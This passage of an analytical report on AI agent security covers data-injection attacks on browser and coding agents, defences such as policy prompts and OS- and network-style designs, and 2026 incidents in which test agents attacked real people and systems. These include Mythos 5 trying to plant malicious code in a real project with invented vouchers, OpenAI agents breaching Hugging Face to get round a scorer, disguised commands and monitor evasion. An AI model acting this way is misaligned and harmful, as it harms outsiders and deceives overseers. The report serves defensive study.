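Conventional software's standard protection against this trick is to mark any punctuation in the body as ordinary text, so that a program can't read it as the start of a new label. Language models don't follow such strict reading rules, and Choi and colleagues found that they often accepted the forged labels even when the punctuation was marked or slightly wrong.

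Across six models, the attacks succeeded 31 to 43 per cent of the time on data in JSON, a common format for passing information between programs, and 33 to 100 per cent of the time on the structure of web pages. Choi and colleagues also tested advanced defences against injection. Ordinary instruction injection got past them at most 0.7 per cent of the time, while data injection did so up to 50 per cent of the time.

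Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on real products. They made browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, click on things the attacker had chosen. They got coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, to run harmful commands by making a stranger's comment appear to come from the project's maintainer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports. The attacker must know the format in which an agent receives its data, but the researchers think an attacker can usually find this out.

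These results support Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that separating instructions from data would not be enough. But a forged sender is an easier problem than the forged approvals in their experiment, because the software around the model has a record of who really sent the email and can check the address before the agent acts. It has no record of whether the head of department approved a refund over the phone.

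### What the tests show about defences

Training has made models harder to hijack. When Gray Swan reran its collection of successful attacks, they worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But training aimed at this problem doesn't guarantee a good result. In the competition, attackers beat SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to keep instructions separate from data, more often than they beat the Claude and GPT models. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the special training was useless.

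Published defences, including filters, can look much more effective than they are. Researchers bypassed 12 of them in 2025. Kurakin and colleagues report that most of the 12 had seemed to stop almost every attack until the attackers could revise their attempts.

Filters may still add some protection to a trained model. In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's additional defences switched on. An adaptive attacker with 25 tries at each scenario succeeded in 6 of 80. Without those defences, the same model had failed in nearly every scenario of the main test. The smaller test used different scenarios and a weaker attacker with far fewer tries, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the filters.

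Reflection also tried a simpler defence, adding a short policy to the agent's standing instructions. Under this policy, the agent should treat the user's request as the only trusted source of intent and ignore any instructions in the material it reads. With the policy in place, the fixed attack's success rate against Beam fell from 3.1 to 0.3 per cent in one environment and from 3.6 per cent to zero in the other. For Inkling 1T, it fell from 43 to 1 per cent and from 45 to 5 per cent.

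The policy did little to reduce task completion. Beam completed 1 percentage point fewer tasks in one environment and 1.7 points more in the other, a gain of about one task. Across all 11 models, the changes ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 6.6, with no clear pattern. Any deployer could add such a policy in a few minutes and probably should. But Reflection tested it against only one fixed attack, and an adaptive attacker could look for wording that gets around it. The policy also lets the agent take facts from the material it reads, which data injection exploits.

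A more reliable approach is to design the system so that it separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Kurakin and colleagues name two systems that do this. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything untrusted, and FIDES controls how information may flow through an agent. Ordinary code enforces the limits in both, so an attacker can't remove them by finding more persuasive wording. Dziemian and colleagues also concluded from the competition that agents need this kind of protection, because the same attacks worked on so many models.

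The small downside of Reflection's policy is a poor guide to the downside of these designs, because a paragraph of advice leaves all of the agent's abilities in place, while a fixed program removes some. If a partner at the accountancy practice asks for a summary of a client's email, the agent can plan the whole job in advance. If the partner asks it to read the email and do whatever the client wants, the next step depends on text that an outsider wrote. An agent with a strict design has to refuse the request or ask the partner to approve each step. The share of completed tasks will therefore depend on how many requests are of the second kind, which are the ones people would most like to hand over.

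Given Choi and colleagues' findings, a design also has to keep trustworthy data, such as a sender's address, separate from other data, preferably in code that the model's reading of a message cannot affect.

Two proposals from 2026 borrow this kind of separation from older areas of computing. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer. On such a computer, a user's program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a protected file, and the kernel checks whether the user has permission. In an agent, the software that runs the tools would take the kernel's place and check every request from the model.

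Pirch and colleagues examined four agents that people install on their own computers and extend with add-ons from strangers. The best known is OpenClaw, in which security researchers had recorded more than 100 vulnerabilities within about six months of its release. Another, IronClaw, was designed with security as a main goal. All four put trusted and untrusted material into the same prompt. They also ran the code that controls access to files with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming content, so an attacker who took over the content-processing code could interfere with the file controls. Pirch and colleagues think established techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, but that some of what people want from agents is insecure by design.

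In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose putting security checks in the network. Each agent would have a companion program that intercepts everything the agent tries to send, then allows it, removes parts of it, blocks it or asks the user. The rules would come from a central system that the agents cannot reach. An agent would start unable to contact anything and receive narrow permissions for each task, specifying the destination, type of data and purpose.

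Fixed rules that can stop an agent from contacting unapproved servers can't easily prevent it from sending too much information to an approved one. A restaurant-booking service, for example, may need a customer's name but not their medical history. Tran and colleagues would therefore add rules about which information is appropriate for each recipient. They want ordinary code to check as many of these rules as possible, but their design also allows language models to be used for difficult cases. An attacker could try to manipulate those models, but would still have to get past the fixed rules.

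The proposal is a reference design meant to guide further research, so it has no success rate to compare with the others. It would also remove most of the appeal of unrestricted internet access.

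## The UK government test with open internet and filters off

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents took action against real people and organisations during a cyber security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Unlike in hijacking tests, nobody had attacked the agents. The institute had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the filters their developers use to block hacking. Of the published tests, this one comes closest to testing an agent with unrestricted access and weakened safeguards.

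### How AISI set up the test

AISI measures how well models can hack by running them on cyber ranges, simulated networks built to resemble those of real organisations. In July it was comparing an existing range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on the two ranges. The agents ran in virtual machines that kept them away from AISI's other systems.

The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a network to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt told the agents to act as cyber security experts and compromise three connected simulated environments. It identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. It did not tell them what they could or couldn't do on the internet.

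AISI opened the internet so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capability. Both choices were common among evaluators. Neither model that later caused trouble was on sale in this configuration. AISI left the models' own training and the sandbox in place. In the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer, by contrast, the companies had not meant their agents to reach the internet.

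### What the agents did

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model sold for cyber security work, took 17 of them. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The most serious case began when a Mythos 5 agent got stuck. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a public software project whose name happened to match a keyword from the range. This and a second coincidence led it to a developer unconnected to the test. The agent then planned a supply-chain attack, in which it would plant malicious code in the developer's software and wait for an automatic update to carry the code into the range.

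The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that this reasoning was wrong at every step. The software had no connection to the range, so the plan could not have solved the exercise. But if the developer had accepted the code, it could have infected anyone who installed the project.

The agent publicly proposed its change, as a volunteer might, and invented people to vouch for it. When a stranger warned that the code was malicious, the agent changed its earlier activity to look harmless and kept arguing. The effort lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

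As part of the same effort, the agent sent messages and files directly to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI had never seen an agent target real people this way. The agent also used indirect prompt injection, leaving hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

Agents in separate runs also began to cooperate. One posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

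The 19 actions varied widely in severity, and the two by GPT-5.6 Sol were less dramatic. In one, the agent used a credential that another company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. Four Mythos 5 runs exposed attack tools in a similar way, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

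### How often it happened

AISI published the number of runs for both models, which makes it possible to calculate rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These samples are small. Even if every run had been independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for 9 out of 43 would be about 11 to 35 per cent, and Sol's would be from under 1 to about 15 per cent. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of scope in 21 per cent of runs would still have a 12 per cent chance of staying in scope for all nine.

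The runs were not independent, because the agents shared the same public internet and some used it to pass on accounts and advice. An agent that found a working account could go out of scope more easily than one that had to create its own. One of the two Sol actions depended on an account left over from another run. On a closed range, one test could not have contaminated another in this way.

The count of 17 actions to 2 is even less informative, because most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News calls it "a count, not a rate" and adds that AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Dividing by the number of runs solves only part of this problem. Some prompts contained a mistake that may have encouraged unsanctioned actions, and if Mythos 5 received more of those prompts, the mistake would explain some of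 its higher rate.

AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so an accountancy practice can't use the 21 per cent figure to estimate how often its own agent would do something similar.

### AISI's explanations

AISI found that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The deception arose as they tried one route after another and reached some that involved real people.

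A mistake in the test partly explains why agents went out of scope. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the intended scope, when it was not. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive methods. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

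Finally, nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information) or to use the open internet only for tools. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models trained to behave as intended. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the technical report lists five possible factors, including the disabled safeguards.

A clear rule might have helped. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's office experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote to outsiders without permission much less often once the user stated the limit. But later work on Mythos 5 suggests that a few words in the prompt might not have been enough.

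### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In reasoning that iTnews quotes, the agent judged that GitHub was probably the real site, but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Its reasoning was also inconsistent. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the agent described the project's maintainers as simulated but other people in the same conversation as real.

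Both the model's developer and the institute published investigations of this question on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) drew partly on replays, in which researchers return a model to a chosen point in a recorded run, sometimes change what it sees, and let it continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the model would have made the same choice.

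Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). When researchers inserted remarks about the risk to real people into its earlier reasoning, the share fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack had started, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays. Adding information that the developers were real and the approach was wrong raised this to 5 per cent.

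Anthropic calls this effect "momentum". Infobae explains that the agent's own notes on its progress made the plan look already validated. If so, a warning is most useful before an agent starts on a harmful plan, and an operator who discovers such a plan under way should cut the connection instead of sending the agent a correction.

The institute's investigation gives less reason to expect warnings to work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the original test. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It often justified the attack by claiming, for invalid reasons, that the targets were simulated. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, telling the model that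 its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make it attack less often.

This result seems to conflict with the fall from 83 to 13 per cent that Anthropic reported. Anthropic replayed the original run, while AISI used a replica and gave the model a standardised summary of what it had done so far. The warnings were also worded differently, so the two tests may not measure the same thing. An operator would be unwise to rely on a warning until someone explains the difference.

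Three other models started the attack less often in Anthropic's replays, between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. Two of them, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, are newer than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. The answer matters for internet access because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could behave much worse on the live internet.

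### What the test cannot separate

The replays changed what the model had read about its targets, but they did not separate the effects of the July test's two unusual conditions, open internet access and disabled classifiers. To do that, AISI would have needed four groups of runs, one for each combination of internet open or closed and classifiers on or off. All the July runs had the internet open, and AISI reports no group with the classifiers on.

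The harm to outsiders required open internet access, since an agent on a closed range could not have contacted the developers. Even with open access, agents stayed within scope in 112 of the 122 runs, so access alone was not enough to cause the harm. Operators would benefit more from knowing whether a partial restriction would have prevented it, but the test cannot show this.

The agents needed the internet to download tools, so AISI could have let them fetch files but not upload or post anything, much like the setting OpenAI offers for Codex. This would probably have blocked most of the attack on the software project. An ordinary allowlist might not have, because programmers publish many of their tools on GitHub, where the agent did much of its work.

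The effect of the classifiers is harder to judge. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic said the protections in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour. That is plausible, but it is the company's own assessment, and flagging an action does not necessarily stop it. Some steps in the attack, such as opening an account or praising somebody's code, also look nothing like hacking on their own.

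Even runs with the classifiers on might have been hard to interpret. A filter that blocks hacking could have blocked the exercise itself, ending many runs before the agent had any reason to look for outside help. AISI would then have recorded fewer unsanctioned actions without learning whether the model stayed within its limits.

### What stopped the attack

The first defence to work was a warning from someone with no connection to the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, told the project's maintainer that the proposed change contained malware.

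Two accounts, both run by the agent, told Demir he was wrong. He later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent and had begun to doubt his conclusions. He ran the code in his own sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the proposal.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's own security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The detection depended on the agent using a conspicuous service. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

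The sandbox contained the agents, but they barely tested it. None tried to break out or attack AISI's systems, because they already had permitted internet access.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it did not count the hours that Demir and the maintainer spent dealing with invented people. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

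### Justified access and live monitoring

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access, which was previously the default for this kind of test. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

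The other main change is live monitoring during a run. A live monitor checks each action against the permitted scope as the agent attempts it, and alerts a person or blocks the action if it is out of scope. AISI's system should be able to detect and block malicious agents as they work, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

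A monitor's effectiveness depends heavily on what it reads. Many developers have monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. This can reveal a bad plan early, but false justifications in the text can also mislead the monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on a similar incident of its own, one type that reviews reasoning after the event missed the attack because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Anthropic says its new live blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

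Reading a model's reasoning may be a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour in newer models. Forkast, a news site, reports that a monitor reading only GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of bad cases when the model was prompted to evade oversight, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model. Few users would give an agent such a prompt, so this is close to a worst case. Still, a monitor that checks actions against fixed rules has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. If a test is confined to a simulated network, opening an account on a public website is out of scope whatever reason the agent gives.

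Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at Secure, gave security teams very similar advice in SecurityBrief UK. He recommended blocking open internet access by default, granting it only when a task needs it, and monitoring agents in real time. He also wanted stricter identity checks on people who contribute code, which would help projects that can't control who runs the agents.

### The objection that AISI invited it

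Several outside accounts put more responsibility on the people running the test than on the model. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". A Country News report described the incident as evidence of lax safeguards in the testing of agents that companies are marketing as the future of business. Anthropic stressed in its first public statement that the models' normal safeguards had been removed (reproduced in Shivam, *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*).

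AISI told agents to hack, gave them internet access without rules for using it, and sometimes led them to believe that the permitted methods could not work. It is reasonable to object that AISI should not have been very surprised when some of them looked for other methods.

AISI partly agrees, saying that its design choices and configurations enabled the behaviour to some degree. But it says the misconfigured prompts do not account for everything, and that the deception was more severe than it had anticipated and emerged without anyone asking for it. It concludes that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". The other five models took no unsanctioned action in their 44 runs, despite having open internet access and a hacking task, which also counts against the strongest version of the objection.

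The objection is stronger as a point about blame than as a reason to dismiss the risk. A company could easily give an agent broad access and a vague task, and might not have a security team watching for strange traffic. But most companies would not ask the agent to break into a network, which limits how far the result applies to office work.

The agent's reasoning often described its targets as simulated, which some people would take as another reason to discount the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the justifications of this kind they examined were often invalid, so they recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

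Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the companies' earlier incidents were publicity meant to show how powerful their tools were. The Decoder notes that this charge is harder to make against a government body. AISI does have an interest in showing that its work is needed, but disclosing that its own test had led to attacks on members of the public also reflects badly on it.

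An independent review would help settle how much the set-up contributed. In August, AISI said it intended to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but had not yet agreed the scope. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic covers four incidents in the company's own tests, not this one. The October investigations came from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model, so neither was independent.

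### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, without exposing any outsiders. According to Forkast, the institute reported that Astra successfully carried out supply-chain attacks in simulated environments. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* makes clear that the maintainers it targeted were also simulated.

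OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. The company found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Socket reports that an OpenAI simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in every 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol.

Both sets of results can be correct. An agent may be careful with a company's calendar and still attack outsiders when working on a different kind of task. The rare failures in OpenAI's simulation were not trivial. In one, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it enabled every available action, turned off approval for each, and then scheduled an automation.

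A simulation protects outsiders, but it again leaves open whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this limitation and warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

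## Company tests that reached real systems

In the two company cases with the fullest public record, OpenAI's agents got through a boundary the company had built, while Anthropic's agents used a connection left open by accident. The testers had switched off the cyber classifiers, as in AISI's test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. As in AISI's exercise, the agent proves it succeeded by submitting a flag.

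Each agent worked in its own container with no direct route to the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran a package service on its own network using JFrog's Artifactory software. When an agent requested a package, the service fetched it from a public source. OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate with one another, but they used the same package service, and many of them shared one login to it.

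The service also had flaws that OpenAI did not know about, and agents had been probing it since May. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed Google Drive files that it could not reach, so it tried to get them through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity at about the same time.

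On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. A week later, the package service failed under heavy use by the agents, and staff discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The repairs did not remove the impossible tasks that had led agents to look for flaws.

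Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the next few days from OpenAI's records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents used the board.

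On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and to download four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

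### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to pass their test. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the people who built the test say that some tasks may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Task for task, that makes an unsolved one about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

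(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that it was solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, because they no longer needed the solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

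The agents believed that the scorer would read their logs and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply hand in these flags. Hundreds of them attacked another company to try to get around this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built it, so the agents could have passed on the first day.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face's security staff still had to replace stolen credentials.

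### How OpenAI found out, and what it changed

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. The company said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

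On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. The company replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. By the end of 20 July, both companies knew they were probably investigating the same incident.

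OpenAI stopped the test and shut down the internal research model that had done most of the hacking. It had trained that model to be unusually persistent. The company also removed the package service from that research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network limits. Monitors read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if a monitor reports a serious breach and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

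OpenAI says that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company built them after studying this attack, so the next attack will be a harder test. OpenAI also reports preliminary experiments in which the standard instructions and software around its commercial products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part.

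The outside investigation is valuable because it doesn't rely only on OpenAI's account, though OpenAI limited it in several ways. The three investigators spent six days at the company and concentrated on the week before 13 July. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had around 1,300 very long transcripts to read and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

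The agents' records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator who relies on an agent's transcript needs to know which is right.

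### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises involving Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests for AI developers. Anthropic's prompt told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. However, the two companies had misunderstood each other about how the environment worked, and the machines were connected to the live internet. Nobody checked every connection before the tests began or watched the logs in real time.

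In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. When it had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real website. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. Twice, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

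In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public site that Python programmers download software from. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it tried several ways of paying for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

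Early in this run, the model noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year as 2026. The same model made similar excuses in AISI's test.

An internal research model broke into the third organisation after scanning about 9,000 targets. It later found that the system had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

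Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July, the day after it began its review and halted its cyber tests. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic promised to monitor tests continuously and check its outside partners' systems more rigorously. It also suggested that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. AISI's later experiments with Mythos 5, in which a warning about real people had little effect, make that less certain.

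Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model was the one that stopped, although it did so only after breaking in. The evidence is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because each model faced a different exercise and two of the three models appeared in only one affected run.

Six affected runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic selected runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It did not say how many had a working connection, so this figure does not measure how often a connected agent attacks strangers. That rate could be much higher.

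Anthropic has since searched far more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it later named two failings in the models. These were recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing.

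### Meta's case and the government websites

Meta also disclosed that summer that one of its models had hacked a real company during a safety test. In August, Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reported that Meta was still investigating how its agent had done this, and that agents at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, had also escaped their test environments. These accounts are brief and give little information about the cause.

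On 9 October, Anthropic described a different set of incidents, some of which involved the websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. The company discovered the incidents in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Claude models had run commands on other people's servers by exploiting basic flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and obtained public data by getting around fees or access controls. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* explains that the models had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits in Anthropic's own web tools.

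In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. The police system marked the message as spam, so no investigator read it. Anthropic said it had told the model to carry out tasks online but had not explicitly told it to avoid submitting forms.

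Anthropic considers these incidents less severe than some of the earlier ones and says they had minimal real-world impact. They may still matter more to an ordinary business, because a model needs no hacking skill to submit a false police report, and an accountancy practice's agent routinely fills in government forms.

### Three ways of reaching the internet

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's July incidents, in which a misconfiguration left internet access open, from AISI's test, in which the testers had deliberately allowed it. In OpenAI's case, the agents obtained access themselves.

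| How the agents got access | Case | What the testers intended | What the agents did | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers granted it | AISI's cyber test | Open internet, for downloading tools | Tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software | A student unconnected with the test |
| Testers granted it with limits | Anthropic and the government websites | Online tasks through restricted web tools | Submitted forms and got around access limits | Anthropic, in late September |
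| Testers left it open by mistake | Anthropic's three break-ins | No internet | Broke into three organisations | Anthropic, up to about three months later |
| Agents obtained it | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Software packages, with no direct internet access | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |

The categories partly overlap. An agent that uses a shortened link to reach a blocked page has extended the access it was given. OpenAI had also given some of its agents limited web access in May, and the agents used it to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site that let them reach other addresses.

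The remedy depends on how the agents got access. Testers who grant it deliberately have to decide whether the task needs it. To catch access left open by mistake, somebody has to try the connection before the test starts. Neither step would have stopped the OpenAI agents, which found flaws in an active boundary.

### What egress control would have stopped

A network enforces an allowlist by sending all outgoing traffic through a gateway, usually a firewall or a proxy (a program that makes requests on another's behalf). This protects outsiders only if the agent has no other way out and cannot change the gateway's rules. Isolation is meant to ensure both. A virtual machine separates the agent from the host computer, and divisions in the network separate it from neighbouring systems that have wider access.

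OpenAI's case directly tested this mechanism. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to contact the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls refused the connection. The agent then went through the package service, which could contact outside addresses. Dubach, writing on a personal website, describes the service as an "allowed dependency" that "became an Internet path."

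An allowlist on the agents' own traffic would therefore have added little. A strict allowlist on the package service, enforced by a separate gateway and limited to the public sources the service copied from, would probably have stopped much of the attack, because the service would have had no reason to contact Hugging Face. It might not have stopped everything, because the agents kept stolen data and attack tools in an account on an outside software-hosting platform, the kind of site a package service may need to reach.

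The allowlist for the tests behind Anthropic's three break-ins should have been empty, which would have stopped the models from contacting any real organisation. Even a loose list of sites that programmers need would have blocked the attack on the company with the familiar name and the scan of 9,000 targets, because the list would not have included the company or the targets.

It is less clear that an allowlist would have stopped the malicious package, because a list for programmers would normally include PyPI. An allowlist by itself limits which sites an agent can reach, not what it does there. Blocking other sites might have kept the model from getting the email address it needed to register, but a rule allowing downloads from PyPI and blocking uploads would have been more dependable.

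The list of permitted sites has the same weakness with government websites. An agent that searches for public records needs the relevant agencies' sites on its list, but listing them also allows it to submit a false tip to the police. Limiting the agent to requests that fetch pages would have blocked most form submissions, although some sites use the same type of request for searches and for actions. With link shorteners, a permitted link can redirect the agent to a forbidden page if the tool checks only the first address, so the tool has to check the final address as well.

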